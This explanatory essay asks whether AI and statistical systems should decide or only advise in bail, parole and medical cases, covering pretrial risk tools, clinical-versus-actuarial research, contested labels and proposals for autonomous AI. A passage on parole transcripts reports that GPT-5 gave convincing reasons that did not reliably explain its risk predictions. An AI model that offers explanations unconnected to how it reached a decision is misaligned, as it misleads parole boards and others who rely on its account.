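# Whether AI systems should decide or only advise when their training data is contested

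## What it means for a system to advise or to decide

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use computer systems to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, whether a patient will recover, how much help a family needs or how well an applicant will do the job. An organisation can let the prediction settle the case, or give it to an official, doctor or manager who then decides. The choice gets harder when informed people disagree about the training data, because developers normally use the same kind of data to test the system.

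An unusually large share of the evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing after arrest decides whether the defendant goes free on a signed promise to return or must deposit money first. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial that began there in 2017. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and years in the county. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge also got a printout with a recommendation and the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a points table that turns nine facts about age, charges and criminal history into a flag for violence and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and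 one for new crime.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take a constructed defendant with another charge pending (1 point), an earlier conviction (1 point) and one missed hearing in the past two years (2 points). In the table printed in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), four points make a score of 4 for failure to appear. (APPR, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, supports the courts that use the tool.)

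The score for new crime has been renamed. Researchers built the tool to predict whether a defendant will "commit new criminal activity", according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). APPR's *How the PSA Works* now uses "new criminal arrest", which means an arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. The newer name is the accurate one because court records hold arrests, and an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does.

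### Five ways to divide the decision

At one end of a scale, the person decides alone, as the Dane County judge did whenever the case number was odd.

In an advisory system, a person sees the system's recommendation and makes the decision. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. The label "advisory" covers very different practices. By the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the Dane County judge who received the printout overrode its recommendation in about 24 percent of cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sister trial in four Utah counties, where the rate was about 52 percent, mostly because judges set cash bail when the recommendation was release without it. Utah judges make this first decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers, so courtroom observations cannot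 explain their higher rate.

A score is also separate from a recommendation. The PSA produces only scores. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that each jurisdiction converts these scores into release conditions using its own table, which local judges, prosecutors and defenders fill in to fit local policy, law and resources. Two counties can therefore make opposite recommendations for the same defendant even when the scores are identical.

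In the next arrangement, the recommendation stands unless a person overrides it. Kentucky adopted this in June 2011. According to Alex Albright's slides *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and a judge who wanted something else had to give a reason. Formally, the judge keeps the same power as in Wisconsin, but disagreeing takes more effort. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not get a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She interprets this to mean that a mistake hurts a judge less when the judge can point to a recommendation afterwards.

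Under deferral, a further step towards letting the system decide, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Kentucky also uses this arrangement. In a separate study, Albright (2025) describes a programme there that automatically released low-scoring people arrested for certain misdemeanours and sent everyone else to a judge. The programme has been mandatory since January 2017, and the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) now applies it to low- and moderate-risk defendants on non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour charges. A court employee checks eligibility, but the criteria determine who is released. Outside the courts, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests deferral on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Under a hypothetical audit of the system's rules, 17,471 of the 20,181 kidneys that the system had first resolved would stay eligible for automation.

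At the far end, the system decides every case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives a spam filter as an example. The Dane County trial did not test a fully automatic bail system, and anyone estimating how one would perform has to use cases that judges decided.

Other papers divide the scale differently. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lists twenty types of authority. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes three set-ups, including one that does not fit the scale above, in which the system and the person are equals and the decision goes, for example, to whichever is more confident.

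### How a model learns, and how to score it

A statistical rule is any fixed procedure, from a points table to a machine-learning model, that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. To build one, developers collect past cases, each with its recorded facts and a label, which is the recorded outcome the rule should predict. For a spam filter, the label is a person's mark of "spam" or "not spam". A fitting procedure then searches for the weights on the facts that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Developers built the PSA from roughly 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in the courts, that the PSA's weights appear to be logistic regression estimates that the developers rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

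The following table is constructed. An imaginary system has sorted 100 released defendants into three groups.

| Group | Predicted chance of a new arrest | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Medium | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| High | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All | | 100 | 26 | 74 |

Suppose the court treats the high group as flagged. Ten of those twenty people are false positives, because no arrest followed. Sixteen people outside the group are false negatives, because an arrest did follow. The flag is right in 74 cases out of 100, the same as a rule that flags nobody. If the court flags the medium group as well, false negatives fall from 16 to 4 and false positives rise from 10 to 38. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed arrest, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold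 as normative.

The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the system gave a higher score to a person picked at random from the 26 with a new arrest than to one picked at random from the 74 without, with ties counting half. Of the 26 × 74 = 1,924 possible pairs, the person with the new arrest scores higher in 1,072 and ties in 580, so the AUC is (1,072 + 290) / 1,924, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Real pretrial tools have similar AUCs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six of them with values from 0.64 to 0.73.

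A system is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The imaginary system is perfectly calibrated, since 30 percent of the people it gave a 30 percent chance of a new arrest did have one. But a system that gave all 100 people a 26 percent chance would also be calibrated, even though its AUC would be 0.5 and it would not help a judge choose among them.

Neither measure tells a judge how often a flag is right. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works this out with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, divided by the share of people without it whom the system flags. In the constructed table that is 10/26 divided by 10/74, or about 2.8. By Bayes' theorem,

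odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × odds of the outcome in the whole group.

When 26 of every 100 defendants are arrested again, half of the flags are right. Violent rearrest is much rarer, at 2 to 5 percent in most places. At 3 percent, the same flag would be right about 8 times in 100. To be right half the time, it would need a likelihood ratio of 32, and Pollanen puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it does not change how the defendants are ranked.

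A prediction also differs from a decision. A risk score estimates what would happen if the judge imposed no conditions, but not what cash bail would change. In their Utah paper, Imai and colleagues distinguish four groups of defendants: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, those who would be arrested again either way, those who would avoid a new arrest only with cash bail, and those who would be arrested again only with it. A high score does not show which defendants cash bail would keep from a new arrest.

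### How the data becomes contested

Every figure computed from the table depends on the "new arrest" column. Training data is contested when informed people disagree about whether its labels are correct, complete or the right thing to predict.

Sometimes the record holds a proxy label, an outcome that stands in for the one people care about. A new arrest, for example, stands in for a new crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest varies with the offender's race, among other things, so the gap between arrests and crimes can differ by group. Many studies also count a petty misdemeanour and a serious felony as the same event, a practice that *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026) examines in New Mexico. Suppose that four of the ten false positives in the constructed table did commit crimes that nobody reported.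 The same flag would then be right about arrest in 10 cases out of 20 and right about crime in 14.

Outcomes can also be missing because of what earlier decision-makers did. All 100 people in the table were released. If a judge had jailed another 30, they would appear in neither column, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Labels that exist only for cases decided one way are called selective labels. They mislead most when judges jailed people for reasons missing from the record, because released people with the same recorded details are then a poor guide to what the jailed people would have done.

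Experts may also disagree about what the label should be. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants a system to pick out good employees. The employer could define a good employee as one who sells the most or as one who is never late. If poorer staff live further from work and are late more often, a label based on punctuality counts against them however much they sell. Better records would reduce the problem of unreported crime, but an employer with better records would still have to decide what makes a good employee.

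### Three questions about one system

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between whether a system predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions with its advice. People who argue about these tools often conclude that a system should decide, or will help, because it predicts well, though neither follows.

The answers can differ because the system and the judge work from different material. The system has only the recorded facts, while the judge also has private information, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo that the system cannot see. Fatigue or a defendant's manner can add noise to the judge's decision. Sentencing also has aims that the predicted outcome leaves out, such as fair punishment and deterrence, which are called omitted payoffs. So a system can predict fairly well and still do worse than judges, or do better than judges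 and change nothing because they ignore it. Its advice can even do harm if people follow it when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias.

The PSA predicts better than chance, but Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if its recommendation had decided every case in Dane County, it would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for violent arrests. It also tended to recommend cash bail needlessly. Giving the judge the PSA printout barely changed the judge's error rate. These results cover one tool and, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, one judge. They also count errors only against the recorded outcome. When Imai and colleagues analysed the Utah trial in 2026 and gave weight to the effects of bail itself, they reached substantively different conclusions about which policies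 do well.

All three questions use the same labels, so a dispute over the labels affects every answer. There are three main views on what to do about this. Some people would let the system decide because, they argue, it makes fewer and more consistent errors than people do, even with imperfect labels. Others would leave the decision to a person, who can notice what is missing from the record and be held accountable for the result. A third group thinks courts and agencies should not decide such cases by prediction at all, whether by a model or a judge.

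## How statistical rules compare with expert judgement

All three views depend partly on how well a fixed rule predicts compared with an experienced person who has studied the same case. Researchers have tested this since the 1920s, starting with parole.

### Burgess's parole table

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist, worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which facts about a prisoner were associated with success or failure after release. He settled on 21, including age, type of offence, previous offences, whether the man had ever held a job and his father's nationality. Each fact counted 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and the total was the prediction. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the results from Burgess's 1928 report for the highest and lowest scorers. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one committed another crime.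 Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

Burgess compared his forecasts with those of prison psychiatrists. Later accounts give different figures for the points table. One set comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts at length, and the other comes from Recht. The figures below are the shares of forecasts that came true.

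| Forecaster | When forecasting success | When forecasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Points table, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
| Points table, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

In Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the table at picking the men who would succeed and clearly worse at picking the men who would fail. In Recht's figures, the table did at least as well as either psychiatrist at both. The psychiatrists also had an advantage that the percentages don't show, because they put some men in a "doubtful" group that doesn't count against them, while the table produced a forecast for everyone. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) corrected the size of the study to 3,000 men and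 three psychiatrists, and its description of the result fits the 1954 figures.

Few people would now defend a father's nationality as a reason to keep someone in prison. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places Burgess's table in the history of eugenic criminology. Burgess, however, argued for a more liberal parole system. According to Recht, he thought a table would be fairer and less political than the discretion it replaced.

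### Meehl's question

Meehl wanted to know whether formulas also beat experts at other kinds of prediction. According to Recht, Meehl set conditions for the comparison. The question, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, must have a short list of possible answers. Meehl left open-ended questions to clinicians. The rule and the expert must work from the same data, and whoever scores them must count how often each is right over many cases.

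Meehl separated the kind of data from the way someone combines them, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient like any other item. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 percent for the psychiatric staff.

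The experts often had more data than the rule. Sarbin had a clerk at the University of Minnesota predict the first-term grades of 162 students from their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors had both of these, plus several other test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. Among women the two methods did about equally well, with correlations between predicted and actual grades of 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counsellors. Among men the clerk did better, with 0.45 against 0.35.

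By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical rules with clinicians' judgement, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception had inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalising from these results because almost all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis or success in training. He also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their formulas on the same people they had used to build them, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

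### Seventy years of counting

The largest review is a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, which Grove and Meehl had already summarised in 1996. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s in which at least one person and one mechanical procedure predicted human behaviour or something about health. They excluded studies in which the person and the procedure made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could decline the hard cases while the rule had to predict them all. They found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. In most studies the clinicians had more information than the rule, and they never had less.

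The team counted a study as a win for one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly that between 50 and 60 percent accuracy. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. The eight had no obvious subject or profession in common, so they did not identify a field where experts reliably do better. More experience or training made little difference. A smaller meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006 had similar results. Recht reports that 52 percent of its 48 predictions favoured the statistical method, 38 percent were comparable and 10 percent favoured clinicians.

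The philosophers Bishop and Trout concluded from this record that, on problems of social prediction, a statistical rule is at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more reliable. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling.

The rule and the expert tied in almost half of Grove's studies, so the comparison depends a lot on how one counts ties. Grove and Meehl would count them for the rule because it is usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But an agency that values a personal hearing for its own sake could reasonably count the ties for the expert.

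The legal scholar Sonja Starr also argued in 2014 that most of these studies came from fields far from criminal justice, such as medical diagnosis or business failure, and that the average advantage of statistical rules was not dramatic. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, found that the evidence on offending was weaker than its reputation suggested. The nine systematic reviews they found all concluded that structured assessment was better, but none had compared risk tools with unaided judgement directly. Of the 46 underlying studies of judgement, two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Many had not recorded anyone's estimate of risk and instead treated a decision, such as whether to release a patient, as a forecast, although a board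 may release someone for many reasons besides low risk.

Viljoen and colleagues therefore announced a new, preregistered review of direct comparisons. A preregistered meta-analysis has since pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements, and it favours the tools over expert judgement. For predicting offending, this is better support than the older reviews offered, because the researchers fixed their methods before they saw the results.

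In a much-discussed 2018 experiment, Dressel and Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the participants were told after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right. Judges and psychiatrists rarely get such feedback. When Lin's team withheld it, risk tools clearly did better than people.

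The evidence from medicine is less favourable to rules. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions about patients with a model's. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the doctors. Doctors therefore ranked their patients about as well as the models did. Their probabilities were less well calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration.

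This review is weak evidence against the older research, since 39 of its 41 studies had a high risk of bias, but it does make it hard to claim that statistical rules outperform experts everywhere. One possible reason they might not is that a doctor at the bedside sees much that never reaches the model, and that these observations predict a patient's survival better than an interviewer's impression predicts a stranger's future conduct.

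### Why rules tend to win

Experts are often good at noticing relevant facts but poor at combining them. In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files rated a set of fairly complex factors from a client's first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. The same readers' overall forecasts from the same interviews were no better than chance, and the readers did not agree with one another.

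Part of the trouble is that people do not treat the same facts in the same way twice. A constructed case shows how much this costs. Suppose a clinician always weighs the facts alike, except that her mood and the previous patient push each forecast up or down at random. A formula fitted to her past forecasts will recover her usual weights and leave out the random part. If M is the formula's forecast and J is hers, then

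correlation of J with the outcome = correlation of M with the outcome × (standard deviation of M / standard deviation of J).

If the random part makes up 36 percent of the variance in her forecasts, the ratio on the right is 0.8. A formula with a correlation of 0.50 then outperforms the clinician, whose correlation is 0.40, even though the formula is built only from her own habits. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted linear formulas to diagnoses that clinical psychologists had made from personality tests, and found that the formulas were more accurate than most of the psychologists they were modelled on.

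The calculation assumes that her departures from her usual weights are random. If she is responding to something important that the formula leaves out, removing them makes the forecasts worse.

The formula's weights matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a sum with equal weights often does very well, and Grove and Meehl cite a large body of supporting mathematics and examples, including some in which researchers had scrambled the weights at random. Equal weights work because useful predictors tend to be correlated. In a constructed example with three facts, each correlated 0.3 with the others, a formula that weights them 3, 2 and 1 and a formula that weights them equally give scores that correlate at about 0.97, so they put people in nearly the same order. Burgess's table worked for the same reason. Careful weighting still helps a little. In the 136 studies, weighted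 linear formulas did best and raw unweighted sums did less well.

Equal weights also help address the practical objection that a formula from one clinic may not suit another. Grove and Meehl reply that if the best weights differ a lot between two populations, an unweighted sum will usually generalize better than either set of weights. They add that clinicians trained elsewhere also bring a formula with them, a mental one that has not been validated.

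This may be one reason why complex models have not replaced simple ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that advanced machine learning is still rarely used in practice to assess crime risk, and suggest its opacity may have slowed its spread.

These findings do not mean that people are bad judges in general. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, revised 2025), a set of notes, compares them with separate experiments in which simple rules of thumb serve people well in everyday life. Both sets of results could be true if a clinician's method is about as accurate as a human brain can manage with limited time and information. A formula may then do better because computers do arithmetic more easily than people. The notes do not settle the question, and they offer another possibility, that the experiments do not reproduce the conditions in which clinicians normally work.

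The consistency of a statistical rule also has limits. A rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time, but developers can often build many rules that are equally accurate overall and classify particular people differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and proposes a "lowest-risk policy" for handling these differences. Whether a prisoner counts as high risk may depend on which of several equally accurate models the developers happened to choose.

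### What scoring on average settles

Recht offers a different explanation, which is that Meehl's conditions nearly guarantee the result. His argument is short enough to follow in full.

Sort people into groups so that everyone in a group has exactly the same recorded data. Within a group, whoever makes the predictions must give everyone the same number, p, because the data contain nothing to tell them apart. Let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome happens, and let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the result is y, where y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty in the group is

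q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The best value of p therefore depends only on q and the choice of penalty. With the Brier score, (p − y)², a common choice, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. So the best prediction for a person is the rate at which the outcome happens among people with the same data. An actuary's table is an estimate of that rate.

In the medium group of the previous section's constructed table, 12 of 40 people had a new arrest. Predicting 30 percent for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21. A judge might instead pick 20 of the 40 on a hunch, predicting 50 percent for them and 10 percent for the others. If her hunches are no better than chance, her expected penalty is 0.25. If they are good, and 10 of the 12 arrests fall among the people she picked, her penalty is 0.17, lower than the table's. But in that case she has seen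 something missing from the recorded data, which the condition of equal data does not allow.

Nobody knows q in advance, so a rule has to estimate it from past cases. That works if new cases resemble old ones, and Recht warns that they often stop doing so. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while hospitals may leave a risk score unchanged for decades. Dividing past cases into narrower groups also quickly leaves too few in each. Grove and Meehl note that sorting cases by ten yes-or-no facts already produces 1,024 groups.

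Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the statistical method is almost certain to win. He calls this result "metrical determinism" and titles that part of the paper "A rigged game". He objects that a doctor or trial judge often considers benefits that no score captures, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. He also worries that experts who defer to rules all day will lose their skill. Recht still thinks statistical rules help with the problems Meehl identified, which are multiple-choice questions about simple actions, with machine-readable data.

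The objection that statistics about groups don't apply to individuals is an old one. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. Grove and Meehl, who defend statistical rules, reply with the example of a patient who asks a physician how often a recommended operation succeeds. Nobody would be reassured if the physician answered that the patient is unique and percentages are irrelevant. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had argued in 1952 that if each patient were truly unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients would be as useless as a table of statistics.

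This answers Allport better than it answers Recht. The physician's percentages matter because the patient and physician already agree on what counts as success. When people disagree about that, they cannot settle it with an average score. The derivation holds for any label. If the label is a new arrest, the best prediction is the arrest rate, and a perfect score shows only that the rule predicts arrests.

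However, the derivation explains less of the historical record than Recht suggests. It assumes that both sides have the same data, but in most of Grove's studies the clinicians had more. Clinicians with extra information could have beaten the table under average scoring, as the judge with good hunches does above, but mostly they did not. That is a finding about clinicians that the scoring method does not explain.

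### The broken leg

Meehl's example of information that a formula lacks has become the standard one. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Clinicians often argue that their cases involve many such "broken legs", facts too rare for anyone to have built into a rule.

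Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. In yes-or-no predictions, a clinician and the formula have the same hit rate on the cases where they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would do better than the formula overall, and the studies show that they do not. Where a study ended in an exact tie, the clinicians' departures were right about half the time. According to Grove and Meehl, clinicians miss this because they remember the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented and forget the correct predictions that they would have overturned.

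The hip cast is unusual because anyone can see it and everyone knows that a man in one does not walk to the cinema. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart is less sure of that fact and of what it implies about reoffending.

Even so, they do not conclude that experts should never depart from a formula. Many disagreements come from the inconsistent weighting described earlier, not from special facts, and these could hide a smaller number of good corrections. In a constructed example, a clinician and a formula disagree on 200 cases, and the formula is right in 120 of them. In 30 of the 200, the clinician has spotted a special fact that the formula leaves out, and she is right in 27 of those. In the other 170, she is right in only 53.

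| Policy in the 200 disputed cases | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the formula | 120 |
| Always follow the clinician | 80 |
| Follow the clinician only on the 30 broken legs | 144 |

The third policy is the best, and close to what Meehl recommended in a 1957 article on when to use one's head instead of the formula. Clinicians should accept that the formula usually does better and depart from it rarely, for clear and strong reasons. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could do this. The comparisons in this section mostly set unaided experts against rules, so they cannot show what happens when an expert sees the rule's advice before deciding.

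### Language models and the written record

A statistical rule can use only information that someone has put into a form it can process. Recht notes that computers could barely recognise printed characters in 1986, when Meehl looked back on his book. Grove and Meehl insisted that anything in a document can be coded, for example by counting how often informants call a boy aggressive, but someone had to decide what to count.

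Hong analysed 35,105 California parole hearings for people serving life sentences. She writes in her Stanford dissertation that the hearings produce almost no structured data, only long transcripts. When GPT-3 was current, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explained that early large language models like it struggled with these transcripts. Developers had mostly applied such models to passages of 500 to 1,000 words, and a hearing transcript averages 10,000.

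Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, asked seven large language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. They compared the predictions with those of a machine-learning model they had trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 predicted better than that model without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

A language model of this kind is a mechanical procedure in Meehl's sense, since a computer carries it out, but it does not work from a table of past rates for the outcome in question. Laqueur and Copus describe it as a mixture that combines information by algorithm, as an actuarial method does, and brings general knowledge to a case, as a clinician does. It can also use rare details that no list of variables includes. If a prisoner mentions at the hearing that he has a serious illness, a points table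 ignores it, but a language model may use it. Meehl's restriction to structured data therefore no longer marks off information that only experts can use, except for facts that never reach the written record.

The improvement seems to come from the text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tried a language model on a data set about defendants that had only structured variables and no text. The researchers hoped that the model's general knowledge of reoffending would help, but its predictions explained nothing beyond what the existing variables already did.

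The parole result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The sample of 113 is small, and because Laqueur and Copus tried seven models, the best one's lead may be partly luck. The language models were given transcripts while the trained model was given administrative records, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a better method from that of better data. It also compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would predict better than the commissioners who sat through the hearings. The outcome being predicted was rearrest, which has all the problems of using arrest as a measure of crime.

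Unlike a points table, a language model can give reasons for its prediction in a particular case, so Laqueur and Copus also examined the reasons GPT-5 gave. These did not reliably explain its predictions. A parole board could read a convincing account of a prisoner's risk that had little to do with how the model estimated it.

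## The case for letting the system decide

Some people who accept that statistical rules usually match or outperform experts also argue that the rules should make the decisions. Their argument has three premises.

1. For a certain kind of decision, the system predicts more accurately than the person who would otherwise decide.
2. If that person can override the system, accuracy falls on average.
3. Lost accuracy harms people.

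Supporters conclude that the system should normally make certain kinds of decisions. They have to make the case for each kind separately, because setting insulin doses well is not evidence that a system can predict who will miss a court date.

Premise 2 needs its own evidence, because a person who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its results by overriding it only for very good reasons, as in the broken-leg example. But this gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a doctor overrides it on 10 of them. If the system is right 700 times, all ten overrides could be corrections. If it is right 999 times, at most one can be. Even if the doctor catches that one error, her other nine overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, and the number of right answers falls from 999 to 991. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the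 University of Pennsylvania, made the same point about a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time, in an interview that Southwick published as *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). The doctor could avoid this loss by overriding far less often, so the argument also depends on how people use the power to override.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl defended premise 3 in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), arguing that better diagnoses and better predictions of violence and parole violations clearly benefit individuals and society. They gave the example of a clinician who confidently and wrongly diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. A more cautious statement would spare the patient and the family a lot of misery, and statistical methods encourage such caution by showing how little anyone can predict. Grove and Meehl later said more bluntly that when the stakes are this high, using the less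 accurate of two methods is unethical as well as unscientific. On this view, experts' preference for their own judgement does not justify relying on it, because the extra mistakes harm other people.

### Presumptive release and detention

The law professor Christopher Slobogin, in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), applies this argument to bail. He thinks that American courts jail far too many people before trial, and that judges will keep doing so unless the law normally requires them to follow a validated risk tool such as the PSA. Under his proposal, except in unusual circumstances, a court could detain a defendant only if the tool showed a high risk of flight or crime.

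Slobogin would let the judge override the system only on extremely persuasive evidence, such as a defendant's threat to kill his wife if released. An override could also favour the defendant, for example if he missed two earlier hearings but has since got a job and a car. These cases resemble Meehl's broken-leg example, in which a rare fact missing from the formula justifies overriding its prediction.

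Slobogin also requires that developers train the tool on local data and re-evaluate it periodically, that its probabilities be well calibrated, and that it separate high-risk from low-risk people well. The PSA does not automatically meet the local-data requirement, because its developers pooled cases from many places.

Slobogin's proposal would release most defendants. In Cook County, Illinois, the Public Safety Assessment rated 7 percent of arrestees as high risk for missing court and 8 percent as high risk for violent crime. Slobogin accepts that more released people might be arrested again or miss court, but argues that a long detention should require a risk close to the level of certainty police need for an arrest. That standard is probable cause, which judges put at about 45 percent certainty on average.

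This benchmark may be too high for the tool he recommends. Slobogin cites a New Mexico study that found a false positive rate of 71 percent even if courts detained only people with the highest score, 6. If that means 71 of every 100 people detained would not have been arrested again, their risk was about 29 percent. A court that applied the benchmark would then have to release most people with even the highest score.

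For premise 2, Slobogin relies on Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where release rates rose sharply after judges began using a risk tool and then gradually fell back. Stevenson suggested that judges had overridden the tool when it was right, which Slobogin says is conjecture. The falling release rate shows that judges moved away from the tool's advice, but not that they were wrong to do so.

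He also cites figures from a study of 2,298 arrestees in San Francisco.

| Arrestees | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |

The PSA would have detained a smaller share of Black arrestees than of white ones, while the judges detained a larger share. Slobogin takes this as evidence that following the tool could reduce racial bias as well as the number of people in jail. But the table counts detentions and doesn't measure errors. The judges were much stricter with every group, and a legislature could make them more lenient without giving them a risk tool.

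The evidence for premise 1 is mixed on bail decisions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that New York could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people before trial, without increasing crime, by using a machine-learning model to choose whom to detain. In Dane County, however, the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge. The New York estimate is for a different tool, so it doesn't support making the PSA binding.

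### Medical care without a physician's override

The boldest recent version of the argument is about medicine. In August 2026 the journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They claim that large language models already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better at these tasks than physicians with or without AI, and think it will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

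*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises the main studies that supporters cite. In one, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations, some by other physicians and some by AMIE, a Google system. They rated AMIE favourably 97 percent of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50 percent for the other physicians. For taking a medical history, the figures were 85 and 50 percent.

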